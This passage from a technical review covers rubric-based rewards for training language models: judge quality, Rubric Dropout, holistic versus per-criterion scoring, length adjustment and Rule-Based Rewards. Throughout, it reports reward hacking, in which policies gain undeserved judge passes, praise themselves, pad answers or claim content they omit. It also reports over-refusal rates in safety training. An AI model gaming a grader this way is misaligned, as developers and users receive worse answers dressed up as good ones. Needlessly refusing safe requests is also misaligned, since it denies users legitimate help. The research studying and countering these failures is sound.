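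The planted biases are simpler than real ones because each run has only one, and it always adds the same amount to the reward. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often a detector would raise a false alarm.

### Stronger judges and checks for evidence

The most direct way to reduce undeserved passes is to use a better judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge greatly reduced them, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the new passes. Cost also limits this approach, because the judge has to grade every response sampled during training.

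A developer can also change what the judge must find before it passes a criterion. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes the criterion. Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*, meaning credit for information or an action missing from the response.

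One experiment tested how much verdicts depend on the required content, using 1,000 responses that a judge had passed on a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each response. One removed everything that met the criterion, and the other removed only generic statements. The table shows how many responses still passed after each edit.

| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
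|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the content that a criterion required therefore changed fewer than a third of the verdicts. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left traces of that content behind, the first column overstates the problem, but such errors would have to be very common to account for figures this high.

A single false pass can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four responses truly deserve 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If the judge wrongly passes the first one on a criterion worth 0.2, that response gets the highest reward in the group and a positive advantage, although it is the worst of the four.

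MetaRubric's judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three is the criterion's final score, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 in the stent example would give 0.1. The method also revises criteria and weights during training, and it rewards responses that a small model can use to answer questions about the case.

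Compared with ordinary GRPO, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points and the accuracy score on HealthBench Hard by about 2.5 to 3.2 points. Much of the HealthBench Hard gain didn't require the new reward. Qwen3-4B scored 10.6 there with ordinary GRPO, 13.0 with MetaRubric, and 13.3 with Dr. GRPO, a different version of GRPO. Removing only the evidence checks from MetaRubric lowered its score by 1.2 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that MetaRubric solves the problem is weaker than the deletion test's evidence that the problem exists.

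A simpler check is to make the judge quote the text that justifies each pass. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric while leaving out the required derivation or explanation. When regrading its responses, the researchers told the judge not to accept such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it passed. In the fever example, "this answer covers all the warning signs" would no longer be enough to pass. The judge may still quote irrelevant text, but a person can check a quotation much faster than the whole response.

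*STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each response twice and gives less weight to rewards that the second assessment doesn't support. In medical training scored with rubrics, the paper reports higher quality ratings from an independent judge and fewer exaggerated claims. A second assessment should help most when it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. If thousands of rubrics include "is well organised", a policy can earn credit on all of them by starting every answer with a tidy list. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random subset of each rubric's criteria when calculating the reward. All responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable, and the next training step drops a new subset. The judge already grades the full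 rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, scored the policy on HealthBench Hard or ResearchQA. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench Hard, peak | HealthBench Hard, late average | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late average |
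|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With about half the criteria dropped, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed but the stronger judge rejected fell from 40% to 37% on HealthBench Hard and from 37% to 30% on ResearchQA. Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. Stopping the ordinary ResearchQA run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop training.

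The HealthBench Hard gains may be noise. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout, and it averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in the runs. Without dropout, the same model scored 23.2. The larger model's gains of six to seven points on ResearchQA are more convincing, although they come from single runs.

Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of a good answer. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria whose verdicts varied most within a group. This scored 27.0 on HealthBench Hard, below the 28.2 for ordinary training. They suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

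Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because a trick can still earn credit from any copy that remains. If three criteria ask for the same thing and dropout leaves each out with 50% probability, it removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group as a whole. Its late averages were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's in all six comparisons. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where an earlier pair of runs favoured ordinary dropout.

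Random dropping can also remove essential criteria. When the fever rubric is missing "says when to seek urgent care", the friendly page that omits this advice scores 4 out of 4 and the terse list of warning signs scores 0. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropping, but they didn't test it. Random selection also can't add a criterion the rubric lacks, such as one against false statements or padding.

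### Adding criteria against faults

If a rubric doesn't penalise a fault, the obvious remedy is to add a criterion that does. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes two general remedies. One adds the same two criteria to every rubric: every part of the response must be necessary, and every claim must be correct and supported. The other has a language model increase the weights of the absence criteria already in the rubric. He et al. proposed criteria that penalise the self-evaluations and other artefacts that their policies used to fool the judge.

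*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the closest available results. Adding one broad criterion to every rubric undid only part of the damage, and penalising needless tests while also changing the weights did not help. A policy penalised for one kind of fault can still commit others.

Giving more weight to a criterion against false statements makes failing it harder to offset by passing other criteria, but it also makes the judge's errors on that criterion affect the reward more. *RubricArmor* repairs defects before training, so developers can combine it with Rubric Dropout or a stronger judge.

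### Is a holistic judge harder to game?

Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without a rubric noticed faults that the rubric missed. This does not necessarily favour holistic judging, because the policy had trained on the rubric and never on those judges' ratings. Any judge is likely to look more reliable before a policy has had thousands of chances to exploit it.

Policies also hack holistic rewards. Yang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on learned reward models, which give a response one overall score. As training continued, the true reward rose and then fell, much as it did in the dropout experiments.

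A holistic judge can also miss hacking that has already happened. In the CHERRL experiments, the policy that learned to praise itself when trained on instruction-following prompts scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. Yet the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

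*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for separate criteria. If a holistic judge weights ten criteria equally, a difference on one of them has only a tenth of its full effect on the comparison, and the resulting preference doesn't show which criterion caused it. This makes it harder to teach the policy any particular requirement. But faking a single requirement also has less effect on a holistic judge, so holistic judges aren't necessarily easier to game. A trick that improves the whole impression, such as a confident tone, could still work well.

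*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to a direct comparison. With the same criteria, training on a single score for the whole rubric harmed appropriateness less than training on the sum of separate verdicts, but the judge that gave the single score was still given the rubric. None of these studies trained a matching policy on a judge without a rubric and measured how much of its reward was undeserved.

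## Criteria against holistic scores in training

Several studies have trained one policy on criteria and another on a holistic score, and the policy trained on criteria has usually done better. But most of these comparisons also change what information the judge gets. A judge with a rubric gets a prepared list of facts and requirements in addition to the prompt and response, which are all a plain holistic judge gets. The improvement could therefore come from the separate verdicts or from the extra information.

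To isolate the effect of scoring each criterion separately, an experiment would train two copies of the same starting policy with the same prompts, judge and rubric. One copy's reward would be the weighted sum of the judge's pass/fail verdicts, and the other's would be a single overall score that the judge gives using the whole rubric. Comparing that overall score with one given without a rubric measures how much having a rubric helps the judge.

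### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made both comparisons. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They trained other policies on a similar number of science prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each prompt after reading a reference answer. In the weighted sum, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.8.

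The table shows results from the first version of the paper, published in July 2025. HealthBench-1k is a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Reward | HealthBench-1k | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| Plain holistic score | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Holistic score, judge sees the reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
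| Weighted sum, four general criteria | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| Weighted sum, o3-mini's rubrics | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Weighted sum, GPT-4o's rubrics | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Whole-rubric score, o3-mini's rubrics | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| Whole-rubric score, GPT-4o's rubrics | 0.319 | 0.366 |

In the last four rows, which contain the clean test, training on the whole-rubric score worked better with both sets of rubrics. This is surprising because HealthBench adds up separate verdicts, which should favour a policy trained on a weighted sum. The lead on the medical benchmark was 0.055 with o3-mini's rubrics but only 0.021 with GPT-4o's, and the smaller gap could be noise. The science scores varied by up to 0.05 between repeated evaluations, so most differences in that column mean little.

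The large rise from 0.082 is also less impressive than it looks, because the starting model had not yet learned to answer as an assistant. The existing assistant version of the same model scores 0.236.

In the ICLR version of their paper, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that the best rubric method beat a plain holistic score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, in relative terms. They had reported 28% and 13% in the first version. The gain also depends on the judge. In a separate medical experiment with four judges, the whole-rubric score beat the plain one by 4.7 points with the smallest judge, Qwen-7B, and by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini. The difference was less than one point with two mid-sized Qwen judges, still in favor of the whole-rubric score.

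### Does the rubric help by informing the judge?

An example criterion in *Rubrics as Rewards* requires a response to identify a particular kind of CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. This gives the judge, GPT-4o-mini, an answer it might not produce on its own.

When the plain holistic judge was given the reference answer, the policy trained with it scored 0.316 on HealthBench-1k, between the scores of the two whole-rubric policies. The information in the reference answers could therefore explain the whole medical gain.

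In the opposite case, the judge gets no new facts but answers separate questions about whether a response is correct, complete, concise and useful. The policy trained on these four general criteria scored 0.247, about the same as the one trained on a plain holistic score. However, four equally weighted pass/fail criteria allow only five possible rewards, so ties may have weakened the training signal.

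In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues looked more closely at the role of information, training on HealthBench conversations outside the test set. They trained all the rubric policies in this table on whole-rubric scores.

| Reward | HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Plain holistic score | 0.239 |
| Holistic score, judge sees the reference answer | 0.317 |
| Rubric that o3-mini wrote without the reference answer | 0.320 |
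| Rubric that o3-mini wrote with the reference answer | 0.359 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 0.348 |

Here, turning the reference answer into a rubric worked better than showing the answer to the judge. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, though o3-mini's rubrics might still have contained medical knowledge that the judge lacked. Rubrics that other models wrote without reference answers provide a check on this. Those from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, led to a score of 0.327, and those from the much smaller Qwen-7B led to 0.319.

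A stronger writer's knowledge can't explain these last two gains. A judge seems to do better when it has a list of what a good answer needs before it reads the response, even if the list comes from the same model. But this supports writing rubrics, not splitting the verdicts, because the judge still gave a single score.

The researchers also removed parts of the rubrics. In the revised version, the score was 37.2% with the full rubric, 34.9% with only the essential criteria, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 37.2% without the pitfalls. In the first version, removing the pitfalls gave the highest score, so removing either the labels or the pitfalls has no clear effect. Importance labels might matter more in a weighted sum, which multiplies each verdict by a weight.

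Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls added little because the policy's mistakes are hard for a model to predict. Their instructions may also have contributed, since they required every medical pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A "Does not mention" pitfall penalises an omission, which another criterion may already cover, instead of checking for false or harmful content.

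### Checklists for following instructions

The information problem is smaller when the task is to follow instructions, because the user has already stated most of the requirements. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built checklists for 130,000 real user requests. Four small Qwen models answered each request. Qwen2.5-72B then listed the ways a response could fail, wrote them as yes/no questions and gave each a weight from 0 to 100.

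Although the questions are yes/no, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scores the response from 0 to 100 on each one. The system averages 25 such scores per question to reduce noise. If a program can check the requirement exactly, the system averages the program's 0 or 100 with the judge's score. For example, if the judge's score is 70 and the response passes the program's check, the score for that question is 85. The response's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on all the questions.

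Viswanathan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. They sampled two responses to each request, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on any one item, and trained the policy to favour the better response in each pair. The sizes of the scores affect which pairs are kept, but DPO uses only which response scored higher.

For comparison, another policy learned from the same judge, with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist. The judge again gave 25 scores from 0 to 100, this time for the response as a whole. Other policies learned from ratings of four general qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, or from an existing reward model, Skywork.

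Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, FollowBench measures how often a response satisfies every constraint, and InFoBench measures the share of requirements met. The last two columns are win rates on general chat benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval rate is corrected for length.

| Reward | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
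| Plain holistic score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Four general qualities | 72.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Training with the checklist raised all four scores, while training with the same judge's plain holistic score lowered them all. One reason may be that the plain judge often failed to tell responses apart. It gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and gibberish in several languages. With the checklist, the judge gave the translation 95 and the gibberish 0, although the program check passed both.

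The paper's title overstates the results, because Skywork did better than the checklist on both chat benchmarks. Checklists worked best on tests that count explicit requirements. In the conference version, Viswanathan and colleagues add that the method also improved Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Qwen2.5-72B both wrote the checklists and judged the responses, so the checklists didn't add knowledge from a stronger model. But the checklist policy also had the advantage of many more assessments of each response by its judge, and of programs that checked some of the items. Without the programs, the policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, so the programs explain less than a third of its five-point lead over the policy trained on the plain holistic score.

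Every checklist also included one general item requiring the response to address the request without irrelevant material and to suit the context. Viswanathan and colleagues added it because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The judge that gave a plain score did not have this item. The experiment therefore shows that the whole checklist method beats a plain score, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scoring items separately.

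A reward's accuracy on existing responses poorly predicted its value in training. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward picks the better of two responses, Skywork chose correctly on 98.1% of reasoning questions and 93.0% of safety questions, compared with 88.5% and 71.4% for the checklist scores. Yet training on Skywork lowered the policy's FollowBench score, while training on checklists raised it. The checklists' low accuracy on safety questions is a reason not to rely on them for safety training.

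### KMed-31B and longer answers

The HealthBench results in *Rubrics as Rewards* don't correct for length, although a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The developers of KMed-31B, a medical model, measured both score and answer length when they compared the two ways of using a rubric.

The developers first fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B-IT, a far larger policy than the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, on example answers. Kimi-K3 wrote a rubric for each of 10,000 simulated medical conversations from the conversation alone, without a reference answer. They then trained one version of the policy on the weighted sum and another on a whole-rubric score. The table shows results for both after 200 steps. HealthBench Professional is a newer set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians.

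| Measure | Weighted sum | Whole-rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive criteria met during training | 89.6% | 72.9% |
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, length-adjusted | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted | 44.57 | 53.45 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum learned to meet more criteria, both in training and on the tests. Its final answers were also about twice as long as those of the policy trained on the whole-rubric score, and it did worse on both tests after the adjustment for length.

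When the reward is a weighted sum, a response gains the full weight of each additional criterion it meets, however much it already contains. Suppose a GRPO group has two responses, scored on 20 equally weighted criteria. One meets 16 criteria, and the other meets 17 but is 600 characters longer. Their rewards are 0.80 and 0.85, so the shorter response gets an advantage of −1 and the longer one +1. A judge choosing a whole number from 1 to 10 would probably give both responses an 8, which would make both advantages 0 and give the longer response no benefit.

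KMed-31B's developers similarly suggest that the whole-rubric score stops rising once further criteria no longer change the judge's overall impression, but they haven't tested this. A judge giving one overall score can also mark a response down for padding, whereas a weighted sum penalizes padding only if a criterion covers it.

The coarser score also weakens the policy's incentive to add a useful final point, such as how often to repeat a dose, when the rest of the answer is already good.

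### How the length adjustment works

For an answer with a rubric score of s and a length of ℓ characters, the adjusted score is

s_adjusted = s − c × (ℓ − 2,000)

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. On HealthBench Hard, the penalty per character, c, is 0.0000784, so each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.84 points out of 100. On HealthBench Professional, the same amount of text lowers it by 2.94 points.

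The policy trained on the weighted sum lost 52.37 points on HealthBench Hard, which at these rates implies an average answer length of about 8,700 characters. The other policy lost 18.56 points, which implies about 4,400 characters.

The length penalty c affects the size of the gap between the two policies much more than which one leads. The whole-rubric policy would lead on HealthBench Hard with any penalty above about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters, a sixth of the actual rate, and on HealthBench Professional with any penalty above about 0.9 points. But a developer who considers thoroughness worth any amount of reading would still prefer the policy trained on the weighted sum.

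*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates how many points a model gains simply by writing more. The study collected answers from each model at several levels of verbosity and fitted a line relating average score to average length. The slope of the line estimates the points gained per unit of added length. Subtracting the gain due to length makes terse and wordy models easier to compare.

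A linear length adjustment becomes unreliable far from the reference length. On HealthBench Hard, an empty answer gets a bonus of 15.7 points. If it triggered no penalty criteria, it would score well above the policy trained on the weighted sum, which met most of the criteria but had an adjusted score of 3.82. That low score therefore shows that the policy's answers were very long for what they achieved, not that they were worse than an empty answer.

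The clinical reasoning benchmark avoids part of this problem by scoring any response with a safety-critical error as zero, regardless of length, so a short but dangerous answer earns no bonus.

Very short answers can also lose more content than the bonus makes up for. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system of several cooperating models, reports average rubric scores on HealthBench Professional of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000, and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. Above 5,000, the length penalty outweighed the extra rubric points. These averages come from different questions, some of which may need longer answers, so they don't establish a single best length.

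KMed-31B's developers chose the whole-rubric score for this stage of training. For a shorter final stage, they returned to a weighted sum, with new rubrics based partly on the policy's current responses. When it answers without a reasoning stage, the finished model scores 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol's 38.59. When the scores are adjusted for length, it drops to 25.25, behind GPT-5.6-sol's 41.21, because its answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700.

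### Where only the scoring changed

Besides *Rubrics as Rewards* and KMed-31B, two studies from earlier sections trained policies on both a weighted sum and a whole-rubric score. The table shows their results on a scale of 0 to 100, with no adjustment for length. Scores aren't comparable across rows because the studies used different policies, judges and test questions.

| Experiment | Test | Weighted sum | Whole-rubric score |
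|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, o3-mini's rubrics | HealthBench-1k | 25.6 | 31.1 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o's rubrics | HealthBench-1k | 29.8 | 31.9 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Heart-related HealthBench | 39.6 | 41.2 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 4B model | HealthBench | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| KMed-31B | HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |

Training on the whole-rubric score gave better results in four of the five comparisons, even though the tests are scored by adding up separate verdicts. Several of the gaps are small, and most of the policies were trained only once. Still, the comparisons give no evidence that separate verdicts generally produce a better policy than one score from a judge with the same rubric.

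The whole-rubric score must have some advantage besides shorter answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it preserved much more of the 4B model's appropriateness even though it cut the average length by only about 9%, from 11,700 characters to 10,700.

KMed-31B's result may differ because its judge was more accurate. *Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, which gave many undeserved passes in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Under a weighted sum, a policy can earn reward from each undeserved pass. If KMed-31B's judge made fewer mistakes, the policy would have had to write the required content to earn the reward, and that content also earns points on HealthBench. This is a guess, because none of these studies repeated the comparison with both a weak and a strong judge.

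Lv and colleagues controlled the judging more tightly when they tested GEAR against other formulas for combining scores on individual criteria. Every formula used the same judge's scores, so differences between the policies come from how the formulas combined them. But Lv and colleagues didn't train any policy on a single score for the whole rubric, so the experiment can't show whether scoring the criteria separately was necessary.

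All five comparisons in the table are medical. The checklist experiment is the closest to a comparable test for instruction following, but it doesn't include a policy trained on one overall score from a judge that had read the checklist. Such a policy might do worse than its medical counterparts, because a response succeeds on FollowBench only if it satisfies every constraint, and a response that misses one can still get an overall score of 8 or 9.

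## Steering behaviour by changing criteria

Developers split a reward into criteria to control the policy's behaviour as well as to improve test scores. When the policy behaves badly, they want to be able to edit the rubric and get the behaviour they asked for. Separate verdicts show which criteria a response failed, but not what the policy will do once a criterion changes.

A developer can directly test control by training two copies of a policy in the same way, except that one copy's rubric adds, removes or reweights one criterion. The developer has control if the targeted behaviour changes as intended and other behaviours stay about the same. Suppose a policy tells parents to put a feverish child in an ice bath, and the developer adds the criterion "does not recommend an ice bath". The new policy should stop recommending ice baths but still recommend fluids and explain the warning signs.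 If it recommends cold showers instead, it meets the new criterion but its advice is still dangerous. The developer also needs to repeat the training runs, because two policies trained with the same rubric can differ by chance.

### Rules about refusals

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards are an early attempt at this kind of control. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to specify how a chatbot should handle unsafe requests, which had been difficult with human ratings. Some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means collecting new ratings. The first policy they trained on human safety ratings refused every safe request in their test because the data contained too few low-rated examples of needless refusals.

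The method starts with *propositions*, short statements that are true or false of a response. For example, a proposition might be that the response contains a short apology, a statement that the model can't comply, or criticism of the user's values. The ideal combination depends on the request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief apology and a refusal without criticism. If a user asks for methods of self-harm, the refusal should also acknowledge the user's emotional state. The response to a harmless request should not contain any refusal.

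A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The system then adds a weighted sum to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Some of the φᵢ are probabilities of single propositions. Others are probabilities that a response belongs to a class such as "ideal", which the system calculates by multiplying the probabilities of several propositions. The reward can therefore favour a combination of features as well as individual features.

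The researchers specify a ranking and let a program find the weights. For each prompt that calls for a refusal, a model writes one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The program then looks for weights that give the better response of each pair a lead of at least 1. If a should beat b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + reward of b − reward of a)

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a refusal that lectures the user and 1.5 to the ideal refusal. The loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the judgmental proposition is true only of the lecture, giving it a weight of −1.5 lowers the lecture's reward to 0.5 and the loss to zero. The fitted weights therefore depend on the helpfulness model, and a developer who replaces that model should fit them again, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

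Mu and colleagues trained a large model with Proximal Policy Optimization. Team members then judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Unsafe answers | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human safety ratings added | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Training with the rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers and hardly increased needless refusals, while training with human ratings removed all the unsafe answers but made the policy refuse far more safe requests. The paper's headline F1 score, which combines the two measures, is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human ratings. It weights both kinds of mistake equally, so the model trained only on helpfulness also scores higher than the one trained with human ratings, at 95.8. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than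 a needless refusal might still choose the human ratings. On 790 real requests that a filter had flagged as unsafe, an automated check found unsafe content in 4.0% of answers from the rule-trained policy and 0.2% from the one trained with human ratings.

Side effects on general ability were small. The rule-trained policy scored 74.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 75.9 for the helpfulness-only policy, and the two were about equal on a graduate-level science test.

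The rules also corrected reward models with different faults. When Mu and colleagues added them to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, a medium-sized policy refused 16% fewer safe requests. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data reduced needless refusals by 10% and made the policy safer. This is good evidence that the rules can steer behaviour, because they moved both policies in the intended direction without new human ratings. But these experiments added the rules as a set, so they don't show that deleting one, such as the rule against judgmental language, would change only the behaviour it covers.

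Changing the rules wasn't always the best way to change the policy. Responses to self-harm requests had poor style under the default settings, and the researchers fixed this by training on more such requests, which didn't harm the other safety measures. The policy also depended on the size of the judge, and those trained with smaller judges refused more safe requests. The largest of four judges assessed the propositions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. A developer could therefore write the right rule and still get the wrong behaviour if the judge can't apply it.

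### Adding criteria after something goes wrong

OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using it. The announcement is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't test the effect of changing a rule. In 2025 OpenAI also introduced safe-completions, training that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request should be refused.

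Other developers have added criteria after seeing how their policies behaved. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, for example, added a general item on relevance. These additions show that developers use criteria to correct behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of the criteria's effect than a matched pair of runs would be.

Two experiments described earlier come closer to a proper test. Adding a broad criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* moved the policy in the intended direction but undid only part of the damage. Removing the pitfall criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* had no clear effect on the HealthBench score, but a total score could hide changes in the specific mistakes those criteria described.

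### Changing the weights

A developer who already has the right criteria may want to change only their importance. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on models that turn a written description of a business process into a diagram. Programs scored each diagram on three components:

- Syntax covers 16 rules of the diagram notation, such as having a start and an end.
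- Readability covers 15 measures of size and complexity.
- Faithfulness covers seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

Some of the measures are pass/fail and others are graded, and each component's score is the average of its measures.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on examples of the task, then used a method related to GRPO with four responses per prompt. They compared four rewards. One weighted the three components equally, and each of the others tripled the weight of a different component, raising its share of the total from a third to 60%. The table shows how each component scored with equal weights and with its own weight tripled.

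| Component | Llama, equal | Llama, triple | Qwen, equal | Qwen, triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Faithfulness | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

Only Qwen's readability improved, and its syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.812 in the same run. When the researchers emphasised faithfulness instead, Qwen's diagrams became more readable (0.962) but less faithful. Simpler diagrams are easier to read, and a policy can always simplify, so training may lead to simpler diagrams however the criteria are weighted.

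Llama trained with the syntax-heavy weights scores lower on the syntax-heavy reward than Llama trained with equal weights. Its average component scores give a reward of 0.6 × 0.662 + 0.2 × 0.884 + 0.2 × 0.551 = 0.68, compared with 0.86 for the equal-weight policy. Its result on syntax therefore isn't a trade-off between components. A policy that did much better on the syntax-heavy reward was possible, but training with that reward didn't find it.

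Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, but their experiment is better evidence that the effects of changing weights are hard to predict than that equal weights are best. The results may also depend heavily on chance. They ran the equal-weights reward twice, using two separate programs that should give identical rewards, and Llama's syntax scores were 0.926 and 0.869. When they skipped the training on examples, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839, although the second policy produced a usable diagram for only 39 of the 105 test descriptions and the scores leave out the rest. Of the changes in the table, only Llama's drop in syntax is clearly larger than these differences. Without the training on examples, tripling the weight of faithfulness gave Llama higher scores on all three components than the first equal-weights run.

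The researchers also changed the reward for an unusable diagram from −1 to 0. This made almost no difference to Llama. Qwen's syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and its readability rose from 0.923 to 0.964, because it began to produce nearly the same simple diagram for every description. The penalty was meant to prevent unusable diagrams, but 104 of Qwen's 105 diagrams were usable without it, compared with 101 with it.

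Before reinforcement learning, only 36 of Llama's 105 diagrams were usable, compared with 78 of Qwen's. This contradicts the paper's explanation that the penalty rarely applied to Llama because it produced few unusable diagrams to begin with. The repeated diagram also wasn't an especially good way to earn reward, since its three scores average 0.75, while those of the Qwen policy trained with the penalty average 0.79. Removing the penalty also lowered Qwen's syntax score from 0.875 to 0.784 when training started without examples, so the effect may be real even though its cause is unclear.

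### Why weights don't set priorities directly

Because GRPO compares responses within a group, a criterion's influence depends on how much its verdicts vary as well as on its weight. If a policy passes criterion i with probability pᵢ, the spread that the criterion adds to the weighted sum is

wᵢ × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers about fever include advice on when to seek urgent care, and half use plain language. With weights of 3 and 1, the urgent-care criterion contributes a standard deviation of 3 × 0.14 = 0.42 to the reward, and the plain-language criterion contributes 0.5. The essential criterion therefore has less influence on most updates despite having three times the weight. If the policy later meets the urgent-care criterion half the time, that criterion's contribution rises to 1.5. A weight that is too small at the start of training may therefore be too large in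 the middle. When only one criterion varies within a group of answers, its weight has no effect, because GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation.

Changing a response to meet one criterion can also affect whether it meets others. A policy might meet a plain-language criterion by explaining its medical terms, or by leaving out the medical advice that needs them. Doubling that criterion's weight strengthens the incentive to do either. This may be partly why tripling the weight of critical criteria, along with other changes, didn't help in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

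### Adjusting a weight to meet a target

A developer can choose a result and let the training program adjust the weight to reach it, instead of setting the weight directly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators compared responses on each quality separately and agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

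The researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm. A positive cost means that a response is harmful, and a negative cost means that it is harmless. The aim of training is to

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ limit

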